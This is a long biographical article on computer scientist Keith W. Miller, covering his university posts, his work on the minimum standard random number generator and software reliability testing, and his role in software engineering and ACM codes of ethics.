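# Keith W. Miller: from software testing to computing ethics

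## Training, university posts and present role

Keith W. Miller is an American computer scientist who worked on software testing and became a leading author on computing ethics. Since 2013 he has held an endowed chair at the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL). He is also president of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT).

Computing ethics, also called computer ethics, is the study of how computing affects people and what those who build and use it owe to others. Much of Miller's writing concerns computing artifacts, which are things people make that include a running computer program, such as phone apps and robots. Some of these are artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act on their surroundings with some independence from their makers and users, such as the software in a self-driving car.

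Miller's work on software testing led him to computing ethics. According to University of Illinois Springfield's *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010), he began by using mathematics to work out how likely programs were to crash, and kept running into the question "How good is good enough?" A tester can estimate that a program will fail once in ten thousand runs, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the program controls and who gets hurt when it fails. Miller turned to philosophy for help. He told the university that computer ethics, to him, meant that people who work on computer artifacts should "care about the human impact, the consequences of what they do".

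### Education and early posts

Miller trained first as a teacher, then as a computer scientist. In *About Keith Miller*, he lists a bachelor's degree from the School of Education at Concordia Teachers College (1973), a master's in mathematics from the College of William & Mary in Virginia (1976) and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Iowa (1983).

He taught for much of the time between those degrees. According to his *Keith Miller Professional Experiences*, he was an assistant professor of mathematics at Concordia College in Edmonton, Alberta, from 1973 to 1975 and from 1976 to 1978, before and after his master's degree. He won a Teacher of the Year award there in 1977. At Iowa he was an instructor in computer science from 1979 to 1981, and then headed an image processing laboratory in biomedical engineering until he finished the doctorate.

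After his doctorate he returned to William & Mary, this time to teach computer science, and stayed from 1983 to 1985. He then spent two years in mathematical sciences at Virginia Commonwealth University in Richmond, and was back at William & Mary from 1987 to 1993. Over the same decade he was a software engineering consultant at NASA's Langley Research Center in nearby Hampton, through the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. His other clients included a telephone company and the radiology department of a Williamsburg hospital.

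In *Grants and Awards*, Miller lists a 1984 fellowship for image processing research at NASA Langley, followed by a $29,632 grant to specify and develop image processing software. He and two other investigators later shared $400,000 from Langley for a project on "ultra-reliable software" that ran from 1988 to 1995. Also in 1988, he and Stephen Park published the paper behind the random number generator that carries their names.

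Miller was speaking on computing ethics about a year after his doctorate and well before the reliability grant, so the university's account of a software tester who came to ethics is broadly true but simplifies the order of events. Miller's *Invited Papers, Panels, Talks, Workshops, Demonstrations and Exhibits* lists a November 1984 colloquium at Langley, with B. Spielman, on the personal, professional and public ethics of computing. In 1986 he spoke in Richmond on computer matching, which checks one set of records about people against another, and on the ethics of expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules.

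His publications also show that he worked on ethics and technical problems at the same time almost from the start. In *Keith Miller Peer-Reviewed Publications*, Miller dates an article on bringing ethics into the computer science curriculum to August 1988, two months before the random number paper and more than three years before his main paper on estimating a program's probability of failure. The testing work seems to have given him a sharper question to bring to the ethics. "How good is good enough?" was the title of a talk he gave at a software company in Bucharest in June 1991 and of a 1994 article, written with three co-authors, on the ethics of building and using software.

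### Illinois Springfield, 1993–2013

In 1993 Miller moved to what is now the University of Illinois Springfield, where he was a professor of computer science for twenty years and an associate member of the philosophy faculty. Most of the dates in this account come from his own website, but the university's *Keith Miller named first Louise Hartman Schewe and Karl Schewe Professor* (2009) also gives 1993 as the year he arrived and mentions his connection to philosophy.

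It also mentions his job as associate director of the Emiquon Field Station, the university's centre for the science and restoration of river floodplains. Miller had worked on wetlands since at least the early 2000s, when he co-authored a paper on how draining prairie wetlands affects crustaceans. At Emiquon he regularly worked with Michael Lemke, and they won small grants for floodplain research and made a prize-winning video about mud and microbes. They also applied an idea from ecology to ethics in their article "On robots as genetically modified invasive species", which won the outstanding paper award for 2014 from the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*.

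Miller did much of his best-known work on ethics at Springfield, including his part in a code of ethics for software engineers, his editorship of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, and The Rules, five principles on moral responsibility for computing artifacts. He also consulted for RST, a Virginia software company later renamed Cigital, until 1999, when he began serving as an expert witness on software quality and intellectual property. Springfield made him an emeritus professor after he left.

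### The chair at St. Louis

Since 2013 Miller has been the Orthwein Endowed Professor for Lifelong Learning in the Sciences, a post supported by the income from a gift. The chair is in the College of Education, which is unusual for a computer scientist, but Miller's first degree was in education. Miller also lists the computer science department as a second affiliation. The chair is part of the Des Lee Collaborative Vision, a St. Louis program that links professors with community institutions. UMSL names the Saint Louis Science Center, a public science museum, as Miller's partner and describes the aim as getting school students engaged with science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

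The most regular part of the job has been First Friday, a monthly event at the Science Center, usually with a theme from film, television or games. Miller and his colleagues demonstrate science that fits the theme. Miller lists demonstrations of buoyancy for *Titanic* in May 2023 and of distributed data for *Dune* that November. In May 2024 the subject was "time traps" in programming, namely the year-2000 bug and a similar one due in 2038, when the clocks in some older systems will run out of digits.

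Several of these sessions introduced museum visitors to questions from his research. In February 2014 he and a colleague gave a talk on whether humans, cyborgs and robots count as persons. Two months later he demonstrated the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from typed conversation whether the other party is a human or a machine. On April Fools' Day 2022 visitors could play a game called "Find the Fake Face".

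Robots have been his other main teaching tool. He has run workshops for elementary pupils at the Science Center and six activity sessions at a summer camp for children with special needs, and he worked with the St. Louis branch of Girls Inc. on a robot programming exhibit. The project that drew the most attention used telepresence robots, which are remote-controlled wheeled machines with a camera and screen.

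Patients at St. Louis Children's Hospital can see the Science Center from their windows, but many have immune systems too weak for a visit. Fox News' *Robot helps hospital bound kids go on virtual field trips* describes how Miller worked with hospital teachers and child life specialists to send a robot nicknamed Celia round the museum in their place. Children used an iPad in the hospital to see, hear and talk to people at the exhibits. Miller told UMSL that school districts could use the same robots to keep sick children from falling behind. He had acquired five robots of two makes, reasoning that new technology tends to break and it is best to have a spare.

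In a CNN segment on the project, UMSL reports, Miller admitted to early doubts. Some of the machines around the children in the hospital were keeping them alive, and the robots looked like toys to him by comparison. He said the engagement between these children and those at the museum surprised him, "and I didn't feel so trivial anymore." His account is fairly candid, but it is an organiser's impression rather than a measurement.

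Miller has also worked on teacher training. He was one of three investigators on the UMSL Noyce Scholars project, for which the US National Science Foundation provided $1,193,804 between 2015 and 2020. Such funding was meant to encourage scientists to become teachers, according to IAFOR's conference biography, *Keith W. Miller*. By Miller's account, he has since been a consultant on a $4 million programme of education fellowships in St. Louis, which the James S. McDonnell Foundation is funding from 2023 to 2026.

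Artificial intelligence in schools suited his interests, and he took it up well before chatbots reached classrooms. In October 2013, he gave a conference talk in Osaka on right and wrong in teaching and learning "in the age of robotics". In 2018 he wrote a report on education and AI for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development with M. Berkowitz and M. Bier, and gave a keynote in Tokyo on "who (or what) will thrive" when sophisticated machines meet innovative education. In September 2024 he spoke at a conference in Missouri on "doing the right thing when a robot walks into your classroom", and ran a workshop there on the same theme with two colleagues. He also gave a keynote in Tokyo that year on AI and ageing.

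His recorded remarks to students and reporters mix enthusiasm with worry. University of Illinois Springfield's *Visiting professor talks ethics of robots* (2011) describes a visit to philosophy classes at Bemidji State University in Minnesota, where students watched footage of a four-legged robot trotting over rough ground and another playing the violin. Miller told them that technology was developing extremely fast and that "we're not thinking enough about what that means for us humans." He sounded more enthusiastic at St. Louis, where he told UMSL that one reason he had come was to use robots to connect technology with learning. The two attitudes are compatible, since a child who has driven a robot around a museum is better able to ask what robots are for.

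Miller appears to still hold the chair. His home page described it as current in August 2026, and UMSL's *Meet Our Experts* lists him under the same title. His list of peer-reviewed work has 123 entries from 1985 to 2026, though it counts at least one article twice, once for online publication and once for print. The 2026 entries include an article on academic publishing in the magazine *Computer* and two on how museums and historic sites should present contested heritage, a subject he came to through colleagues in St. Louis.

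### Honours and the INSEIT presidency

In 2000, the University of Illinois named Miller a University Scholar, his first major research honour. The university gives this award to outstanding faculty, and Miller's came with $30,000 over three years.

In 2009 Miller became the first Louise Hartman Schewe and Karl Schewe Professor in Liberal Arts and Sciences. He held the post, which came with $60,000, until 2012. Louise Schewe, a teacher and civic leader in Springfield, had funded it through her will. It was the first named professorship in its college, and the dean, Margot Duley, attributed the choice of Miller to his work with philosophers, biologists, physicists, lawyers and historians. The University of Illinois Springfield said he would use the post to study the ethical challenges that computing professionals face around the world.

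The best sign of Miller's standing among specialists is the Joseph Weizenbaum Award in Information and Computer Ethics, which he received in 2011. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, an early conversation program, in the 1960s and later became a leading critic of artificial intelligence. INSEIT's *Weizenbaum Award* explains that the society gives the prize every two years to someone who has made significant contributions to the field through research, service and vision. The prize is $500, so its value lies in the judgement of colleagues, who in this case knew Miller well. Only INSEIT members can receive the award, and a committee drawn from the society's leadership handles the nominations. Miller's *Professional Memberships and Service* records that he sat on the society's board from 2002 to 2010 and looked after its website for the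 first four of those years.

He later became its president. INSEIT's *Executive Board* lists him as the sixth, in a line that starts in 2001 with the philosopher Deborah Johnson, one of his most frequent co-authors. It is uncertain when he took office, since INSEIT gives 2020 and Miller gives 2021. The four presidents before him each served four calendar years, the last of them to the end of 2019, which supports INSEIT's date. But a four-year term that began in early 2021 would have ended at about the time of the next election, in February 2025. INSEIT's *Elections results of February 2025* (2025) reports that Miller won that election and began a further term alongside two re-elected and two new board members.

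## Random numbers and the reliability of software

Miller did most of his technical research at the College of William & Mary in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He first worked with Stephen Park on how a computer should produce random numbers. He then studied what a tester can conclude when a program has passed every random test. NASA's Langley Research Center funded that work, and his main collaborator was Jeffrey Voas, who completed a doctorate at the college in 1990.

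### The minimum standard generator

Simulations need random numbers, for instance to decide when the next customer joins a queue. A computer usually imitates them with a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a chosen number, the seed, and applies the same arithmetic rule over and over. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and every sequence eventually repeats. A good generator produces a sequence that takes a long time to repeat and passes statistical tests of randomness.

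Many of the rules for generating random numbers in use in the 1980s were bad. In *Random Number Generators*, Park and Miller (1988) reviewed more than 50 computer science textbooks that printed a generator and judged most of them unsatisfactory. The most notorious generator was RANDU, which IBM had supplied for its System/360 computers. It multiplies the last number by 65,539 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹. Dividing by a power of two made the arithmetic fast on binary machines.

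RANDU's multiplier is 65,539, or 2¹⁶ + 3, and its square equals 6 × 65,539 − 9, apart from a multiple of 2³¹. Each RANDU number is therefore six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, again apart from a multiple of 2³¹. Triples of successive numbers, plotted as points in a cube, all lie on 15 parallel planes. Two textbooks from the 1980s still presented RANDU as the generator to use.

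Other generators had stranger faults. One in a 1985 book on the LISP language repeated itself after 125 numbers. Another, from 1986, worked normally unless the seed was 37,911, which made it return 37,911 forever. A generator in a 1985 Fortran text seemed to have a 1 missing from one line. When Park and Miller tried it with 150 seeds, every sequence ended in a loop of at most 21,729 numbers.

Their remedy was an old method with well-chosen constants. The mathematician Derrick Lehmer had proposed the method in 1949, and three IBM authors (one of them a different Miller) had suggested the multiplier in 1969. The rule is

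next x = 16807 · x mod (2³¹ − 1)

where "mod" means the remainder after division, and 2³¹ − 1 is the prime number 2,147,483,647. Dividing each x by that prime gives a fraction between 0 and 1.

Park and Miller used a modulus of 13 to show why the multiplier matters. Starting from 1, repeatedly multiplying by 6 gives 6, 10, 8, 9, 2, 12, 7, 3, 5, 4 and 11 before returning to 1, so every number from 1 to 12 appears once. Multiplying by 5 gives only 5, 12 and 8 before returning to 1. The multiplier 16807, which is 7⁵, likewise reaches every whole number in its range, from 1 to 2,147,483,646, before it repeats.

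From a seed of 1, the first steps are:

- 16807 × 1 = 16807
- 16807 × 16807 = 282475249
- 16807 × 282475249 = 4747561509943, which leaves a remainder of 1622650073

The third step is easy to get wrong. In the comments under Programming Praxis' *Minimum Standard Random Number Generator* (2014), an exercise for programmers, one reader calculated the result by hand as 1622652946, and the site's author corrected him.

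Computers of the time had trouble with this multiplication too, because most could not hold a product that large as a whole number. Park and Miller used a method that Linus Schrage had published in 1979 to avoid the problem. Dividing 2³¹ − 1 by 16,807 gives 127,773 with a remainder of 2,836. The method divides x by 127,773, multiplies the remainder by 16,807, and subtracts 2,836 times the quotient. If the result is negative, the program adds 2³¹ − 1. For x = 282,475,249, the quotient is 2,210 and the remainder is 96,919, so the result is 16,807 × 96,919 − 2,836 × 2,210 = 1,622,650,073. Every number in the calculation fits in 32 bits.

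Park and Miller also published a value for checking implementations. A correct program that starts from a seed of 1 reaches 1043618065 after 10,000 steps. They advised programmers to test their code for correctness, not randomness, since specialists had already tested the sequence.

Park and Miller did not think 16807 was the best multiplier. More than 534 million multipliers reach every value before repeating, and 23,093 of those also work with Schrage's method. George Fishman had just tested all 23,093 for randomness, and 48271 and 69621 did best. Park and Miller guessed that they would switch to one of these, but wanted more testing and experience first.

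In July 1993, *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the original article, printed criticisms by the mathematician George Marsaglia and by Stephen Sullivan, who proposed another test for randomness. Marsaglia had shown in 1968 that RANDU's planes were an extreme case of a general defect. All generators of this kind put their points on a limited number of parallel planes, and a good multiplier only packs the planes closer together. Park, Miller and Paul Stockmeyer replied that they had written for non-specialists who wanted a generator they could understand and move between machines, and that it did not have to be state of the art. The only change they suggested was to use 48271 as the multiplier.

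The C++ standard library has included both versions since 2011, but neither is good enough for large simulations by current standards. L'Ecuyer (2017), in *History of Uniform Random Number Generation*, reports that every generator of this type fails Marsaglia's birthday spacings test once the sample reaches about 16 times the cube root of the modulus. For 2³¹ − 1 that is roughly 20,600 points, a small sample today, and a better multiplier does not help. A modern processor can also run through the full cycle of 2.1 billion numbers in seconds.

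The underlying idea, the linear recurrence, has lasted better. According to L'Ecuyer, simulation still relies mostly on linear recurrences, and some of the best current generators combine several short sequences into a very long one. Park and Miller had already referred readers with special requirements to such combinations.

### When testing finds no failures

Random numbers are also useful for testing software. A tester can draw random inputs in the proportions expected in real use, run the program on each and count the failures. The program's probability of failure is the chance that it gives a wrong result on an input from its expected use. If 20 out of 10,000 runs fail, that probability is about 1 in 500. If no run fails, the same calculation gives zero, which is too optimistic for any program that might still contain a fault.

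Miller, Morell and five colleagues, including Park and Voas, offered formulas for this case in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (1992). The formulas are Bayesian. The assessor starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure probability is before testing, and then updates it using the test results.

The simplest prior treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Two later critics, Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, cite the 1992 paper as an example of this choice. If the tests are independent, a program passes n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this figure and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1, which gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. To get the mean, multiply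 by p and integrate from 0 to 1:

(n + 1) × [1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

The estimate is 1 in 2 before any testing, 1 in 100 after 98 clean tests and 1 in 1,000 after 998. In *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, Voas, Voas and Miller cite the 1992 paper for an estimate of about 1/T after T clean tests, which is practically the same for large T.

An assessor who knows something about the program can start from a different prior. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives the estimate a/(a + b + n). Setting both to 1 gives the uniform case. With a = 1 and b = 999, the assessor expects 1 failure in 1,000 before any testing, and the formula becomes 1/(n + 1,000). This prior has the same effect as starting from the uniform prior and running 998 clean tests, so the assessor needs a good reason for it, such as the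 record of similar programs from the same team.

The 1992 formulas also allow for some inputs being more common than others, and for assumptions about use that change after testing. Suppose a shop's software has passed 998 tests on sales and 8 on refunds. With a uniform prior for each, the estimated probabilities of failure are 1 in 1,000 for sales and 1 in 10 for refunds. If refunds make up 1% of real use, the overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.002. If they turn out to be 20%, it rises to about 0.021. Miller and colleagues thought their analysis particularly suitable for life-critical software and for reusable software, whose pattern of use changes with each system that uses it.

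Testing alone is not enough for life-critical software. With a uniform prior, an estimate of one failure in a billion runs requires 999,999,998 clean tests, which take almost 32 years at one per second, and a billionth is still only the average estimate. Voas and colleagues use a formula from Richard Hamlet that gives an upper limit instead. After T clean tests, the assessor can have confidence C that the failure probability is no more than 1 − (1 − C)^(1/T). Setting that limit at one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 4.6 billion clean tests, or 146 years of testing at the same rate. If a test fails and a programmer repairs the code, the count starts again because the repaired program is a new one.

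If each test takes a millisecond, a thousand computers can run 4.6 billion tests in little more than an hour. But something also has to check every answer, which Voas and colleagues call the most expensive and error-prone part of most testing. Flight software is even harder to test, because it reads its sensors many times a second and its reliability requirement covers a whole flight.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA Langley researchers, worked out that case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. To meet it, a program that receives ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. A tester with one copy of such a system would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

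Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement did not solve the problem either. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They made an exception for very slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, but this does not cover flight control systems.

Voas and colleagues, one of whom worked for a life insurance company, expressed the problem as an insurance premium. They multiplied the largest possible loss by the upper limit on the failure probability. After a million tests without a failure, at 95% confidence and with a largest possible loss of $1 million, the premium is about $3 per run before profit, or $3,000 a day for software that runs a thousand times a day. They hoped that another source of evidence, testability, would lower the premium.

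### Faults that hide from tests

A program can contain a fault and still pass thousands of tests. Voas and Miller explain why in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*. A fault causes a visible failure only if the program executes the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state (the values it holds at that moment), and the corruption reaches the output.

A billing program might square a quantity x on foreign orders when it should double it, and then report only whether the result is over 100. The faulty line never runs on domestic orders. If x is 2, doubling and squaring both give 4, so nothing is corrupted. If x is 5, the program holds 25 instead of 10, but both are under 100 and the report is still right. Only values from 11 to 50 give a wrong report. If 1 order in 20 is foreign and x is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, the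 program fails on 1 order in 500.

A tester does not know where the real faults are, so Voas and Miller estimate each condition separately for every place in the code. To estimate execution, they run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches that place. For corruption, they change the line in small ways and count how often the change alters the program's state. If the state differs in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. For the last condition, they stop the program, put a random value into one of its variables, let it continue and see whether the output changes. Reliable Software Technologies (RST), which employed Voas and for which Miller consulted, was building a tool called PISCES to automate these steps for C programs.

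The analysis also led to advice for designers. Faults are easiest to miss where many different inputs lead to the same output, as when a calculation keeps only the remainder of a large number divided by a small one. Voas and Miller recommended confining such calculations to small, simple modules and checking them by other means, such as proof. They also wanted modules to reveal more of their internal values, though they admitted that this went against the usual advice to hide a module's workings.

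Miller lists eight articles on testability and its uses that he wrote with Voas between 1991 and 1995. The two still write together, recently in short columns on algorithms and society.

Testability analysis can strengthen the evidence from random testing. Suppose the analysis shows that any fault in the program would cause a failure on at least 1 input in 1,000. A faulty program then passes n independent tests with a probability of at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about 4,600 tests. Passing that many tests is therefore evidence that the program has no faults and so will never fail. Without the analysis, the same tests would show, with 99% confidence, only that the program fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Testing alone would need millions of times as many runs to come close to showing that the program never fails.

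That 1% is the chance that a faulty program would have passed, not the chance that this program is faulty, which depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor gave the program an even chance of being free of faults, 4,600 clean tests raise that chance to at least 99%. They raise a starting chance of 10% to about 92%, and one of 1% to only about 50%. Bertolino and Strigini think any substantial prior belief that a program is faultless is implausible in many fields, though possible for simple software built under very strict quality rules.

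The assumption also rules out, before testing begins, a fault that shows on one input in a million, and such rare faults are what make life-critical software hard to assess. Bertolino and Strigini point out that no later evidence can correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability that starts at zero. The evidence for the assumption is also indirect. It comes from artificial changes to lines and values, which may not resemble the faults caused by a programmer's real misunderstanding.

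High testability can even be a disadvantage. If a designer makes faults more likely to show, any fault that survives testing will also cause more failures in use. Bertolino and Strigini therefore argue that when two programs have passed the same number of tests, the more testable one is not necessarily better. Changes that only help testers notice errors, such as extra checks on internal values during testing, are an exception because they do not make the finished program fail more often.

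They concluded in 1996 that testability arguments could not yet be used to evaluate critical software, because nobody had a trustworthy way to measure testability. This is a serious objection to certifying a program by its testability, but it leaves intact the explanation of how faults hide and much of the design advice.

### Priors, real use and later work

The main objection, which also applies to the 1992 formulas, is that the answer depends on the prior and no prior is neutral. The uniform prior puts 90% of the probability on programs that fail more than one run in ten, though it seems to assume little. Bertolino and Strigini argue that people who assess software tend to think in powers of ten, so a failure rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 seems as likely to them as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

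After 1,000 tests without a failure, the uniform prior gives an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. A prior that spreads its probability evenly over the powers of ten, from one in a billion up to 1, gives about 1 in 13,000. Both priors are meant to represent ignorance, but 1,000 tests are not enough to make their estimates agree.

The other weak point is the match between tests and real use. If the tester has the proportions wrong, as with the refunds, a failure estimate can be far too low, and for new software the real proportions are hard to know. An argument that a program has no faults depends less on this match, because a faultless program works under any pattern of use. Bertolino and Strigini count this as an advantage, because testers can then choose the inputs that best expose faults. However, the testability figure has to apply to those same inputs.

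Later researchers kept the Bayesian method but made fewer assumptions about the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) cites the 1992 paper among earlier Bayesian work and uses conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

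Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a program fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and needs to show that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the first 50% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the rest just above 1 in 1,000. After 4,600 independent tests without a failure, the assessor can be about 98% confident that the program meets the requirement. If the initial confidence was only 10%, the final confidence is about 88%. The conclusion still depends on prior belief, but that belief is now explicit and limited enough to debate.

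Salako and Zhao then question whether tests are independent, using nuclear power plants and autonomous vehicles as examples. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead a self-driving car into several mistakes in a row, so a thousand miles on the road are not a thousand independent trials. A long run without failures can therefore mislead, because it fits both a reliable car and an unreliable one whose failures come in clusters and which has not yet met the conditions that trigger them.

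In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. They also find that road testing is futile if the assessor starts below a certain level of confidence that the car is safe enough, because even good results will eventually lower that confidence.

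## Professional ethics: codes, teaching and editing

Knowing roughly how often a program fails is not enough to decide whether to release it. According to the University of Illinois Springfield, this limitation led Miller from testing to philosophy, although his talks and articles on ethics go back about as far as his work on reliability. His publication list shows papers on both subjects in January 1992, when one journal published the formulas for programs that pass every test and another published "Paramedic ethics for computing professionals", which he wrote with W. R. Collins. Miller and Collins had published a paper on Fortran data types the year before.

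*How to do Computer Ethics* describes the paramedic method, a four-step model for analysing an ethical problem. The name suggests first aid for programmers who must decide soon and have never studied philosophy. Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, think such procedures suit engineers, who are used to solving problems, and help them avoid particular traps. But they warn that no procedure works like an algorithm, because complex ethical problems require judgement.

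### "How good is good enough?"

In January 1994, Collins and Miller took up the tester's question of whether software is good enough in an article for *Communications of the ACM*. Their co-authors, P. Wherry and B. Spielman, had spoken on computing ethics with Miller at NASA Langley ten years earlier. Even a program that fully meets a perfect specification can do harm, because people make mistakes when they use it. Whether software is good enough therefore depends on the people around it as well as on the code.

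The article sorts those people into four groups. The provider makes the software and may be a company or a single programmer. The buyer pays for it. The user runs it, like the pilot of an aircraft with computerized controls. Everyone else the software affects belongs to what the article calls the penumbra. The pilot's passengers are in it, since they neither chose the software nor operate it. The callers who could not get through in January 1990, when a failure crippled AT&T's long-distance network, were arguably in it too.

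The article uses an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to decide what these groups owe each other. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Anyone might turn out to be the worst off, so they choose rules that the worst off could accept. In the software version, people negotiate without knowing whether they will be the seller, the buyer, the pilot or a passenger.

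Negotiators in that position would refuse to increase harm to those who are already worst off, and would be wary of adding risk where it is already high. For hard trade-offs between cost and benefit, they would ask whether the decision-makers could defend their choice in public. These principles give each group duties. Providers owe buyers honest information and users proper instructions, buyers owe users software that suits the work, and all three owe the penumbra protection from harm.

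These rules can give a different answer from a count of failures. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists make ten serious dosing errors a year, two of them affecting newborns. A new program would cut the total to six, but four of those would affect newborns. The hospital should switch if only the total matters. A negotiator who might turn out to be one of the newborns would object, and would probably accept the program only if a pharmacist checked every newborn's dose.

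The approach gives no failure rate at which a program becomes acceptable, so the tester still has to judge what the negotiators would tolerate. Applied strictly, it could also block a program that saves many lives but makes a few vulnerable people slightly worse off. Rawls designed the thought experiment for the basic institutions of a society, which people cannot easily opt out of, and it fits an air traffic system better than a word processor.

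Miller made a more practical proposal in 1998, which he called software informed consent. As Loui and Miller explain it, developers would tell customers in plain terms how likely the known faults are to appear and how likely it is that undiscovered ones remain, much as a doctor explains the risks of an operation. Miller had tried to estimate the second probability in his work on testing, but the estimate depends heavily on what the assessor assumes before testing. A seller could choose favourable assumptions and sincerely quote a reassuring figure. Consent also protects only the people who are asked for it, which leaves out most of the penumbra.

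### The software engineering code

A code of ethics can make such duties common to a whole profession. In the 1990s the two main societies for computing professionals, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, set up a joint task force to write one for software engineers. Miller was a member from 1994 to 2000. He wrote the published accounts of the code with Don Gotterbarn, an American computer scientist who led the work, and Simon Rogerson, a British specialist in computer ethics.

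The drafters published a version for comment in 1997, first in an ACM newsletter and then in the magazines of both societies, *Computer* and *Communications of the ACM*. The societies approved a revised text in late 1998, and both magazines published it in October 1999.

The Software Engineering Code of Ethics was the first code written only for software engineers. The short version has a preamble and eight principles, which cover the public, the client and employer, the product, professional judgement, management, the profession, colleagues and the engineer's own learning. A long version adds clauses for particular situations. Under one of these, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications and has passed appropriate tests. This is the closest the code comes to addressing how good software has to be. It doesn't specify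 what makes a belief well founded, a question that the statistics of testing can help answer.

The code puts the public first, and Gotterbarn and Miller titled their 2009 guide to using it "The public is the priority". This order matters when an employer's wishes conflict with safety. Loui and Miller give the example of three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system near San Francisco, who found dangerous deficiencies in the automatic train control in the early 1970s. Their managers ignored them, so they went to a board member, who passed their concerns to newspapers, and the transit system fired all three.

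When the engineers sued, the IEEE told the court that engineering codes required them to protect the public. The codes let them appeal to their profession's agreed standards, not just their own consciences, but did not get them their jobs back, even after an accident had proved them right.

### The 2018 ACM code

The ACM also has a code for everyone in computing, and in the mid-2010s it was still using the 1992 text. Miller and Gotterbarn joined Bo Brinkman, Marty Wolf, Catherine Flick and others in revising it. They again worked in public, with articles on successive drafts in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2016, May 2017 and January 2018. The ACM adopted the new code in summer 2018 and gave Miller a service award for his part.

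Under its first principle, members should contribute to society and human well-being, "acknowledging that all people are stakeholders in computing". The penumbra described in 1994 by then included everyone. The code treats the public good as the primary consideration and has separate sections on professional work, leadership and compliance. It also covers software that testers cannot fully assess. If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, the people responsible must reassess it frequently in use or not deploy it. The code calls for particular care with machine learning, where programs derive their behaviour from data.

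Neither code can be strongly enforced. The ACM can discipline or expel a member who violates the 2018 code, but a programmer can work without being a member, whereas a doctor who loses a licence cannot practise. Loui and Miller noted in 2007 that Texas was the only American state to license software engineers, that the ACM opposed licensing, and that no single organisation represented the profession. Miller's view of licensing seems to have been mixed, judging by the title of a 2012 piece, "IT professionalism and licensure: Yes, but…".

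### Do codes change decisions?

With so little enforcement, the codes have to work mainly by persuasion. In the best-known experiment on this, described in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 moral dilemmas from software work. They reported in 2018 that telling participants to consider the ACM code had no observed effect on their answers, compared with a control group.

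This is good evidence that showing people a code just before a decision does little. It is weaker evidence about a code that students discuss for a term or that an engineer cites in a dispute with a manager, as in the rail case. A study of this size could also miss a small effect. Still, anyone who claims that the codes improve decisions now has to explain how, and there is little evidence that they do so through classroom discussion or use in disputes.

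Another criticism is that codes fail when engineers most need them. According to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), a code is easy to apply when everyone gains but "rather useless" when legitimate values conflict. For example, people may accept that athletes give up some privacy to prevent doping, yet object when a navigation app constantly tracks its users. A code that lists both privacy and the public good does not explain why these cases differ.

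Miller had conceded part of this by 2007, when he and Loui wrote that principles can conflict, as when a professional has to choose between answering a question honestly and keeping an employer's secret. The 2018 code states that it "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Putting the public first resolves some conflicts, mainly those between the public and an employer, but it helps little when both sides concern the public. In those cases, the critics are right that engineers have to rely on their own reasoning.

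The drafters Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson also defended their position in a response in *Software Engineering Notes* in May 1999, before the approved code appeared in magazines. In 2008 Miller answered James Stieb, who had attacked the idea of positive responsibility. This was Gotterbarn's term for a duty to consider in advance everyone affected by one's work, and not merely to avoid blame. Stieb thought it placed vague and impossible demands on programmers and confused ethics with altruism.

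Miller's essay with Loui suggests why he disagreed. It describes a hardware engineer who notices that a computer could give someone a severe shock, although electrical safety is not part of the assignment. The engineer still has a duty to point out the danger, and that duty is neither vague nor impossible. Stieb's objection is stronger against a duty to go looking for harms, because such a search has no obvious end.

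In 2017 Gotterbarn and Miller replied to an article called "Professional ethics in the information age". The title of their reply began with "Yes, but…", the same words that ended the title of Miller's earlier piece on licensing.

### Teaching ethics to programmers

Most future programmers learn about codes of ethics from their teachers, and Miller has spent more time on teaching than on drafting codes. His 1988 article argued for including ethics in the computer science curriculum. Bynum, Maner and Fodor reprinted his work on the subject in *Teaching Computer Ethics*, as background reading from a 1991 national conference where he had coordinated the sessions on teaching. In 1996 Miller, Gotterbarn and two colleagues explained how to add ethics and social impact to the curriculum as a "tenth strand" alongside nine technical ones.

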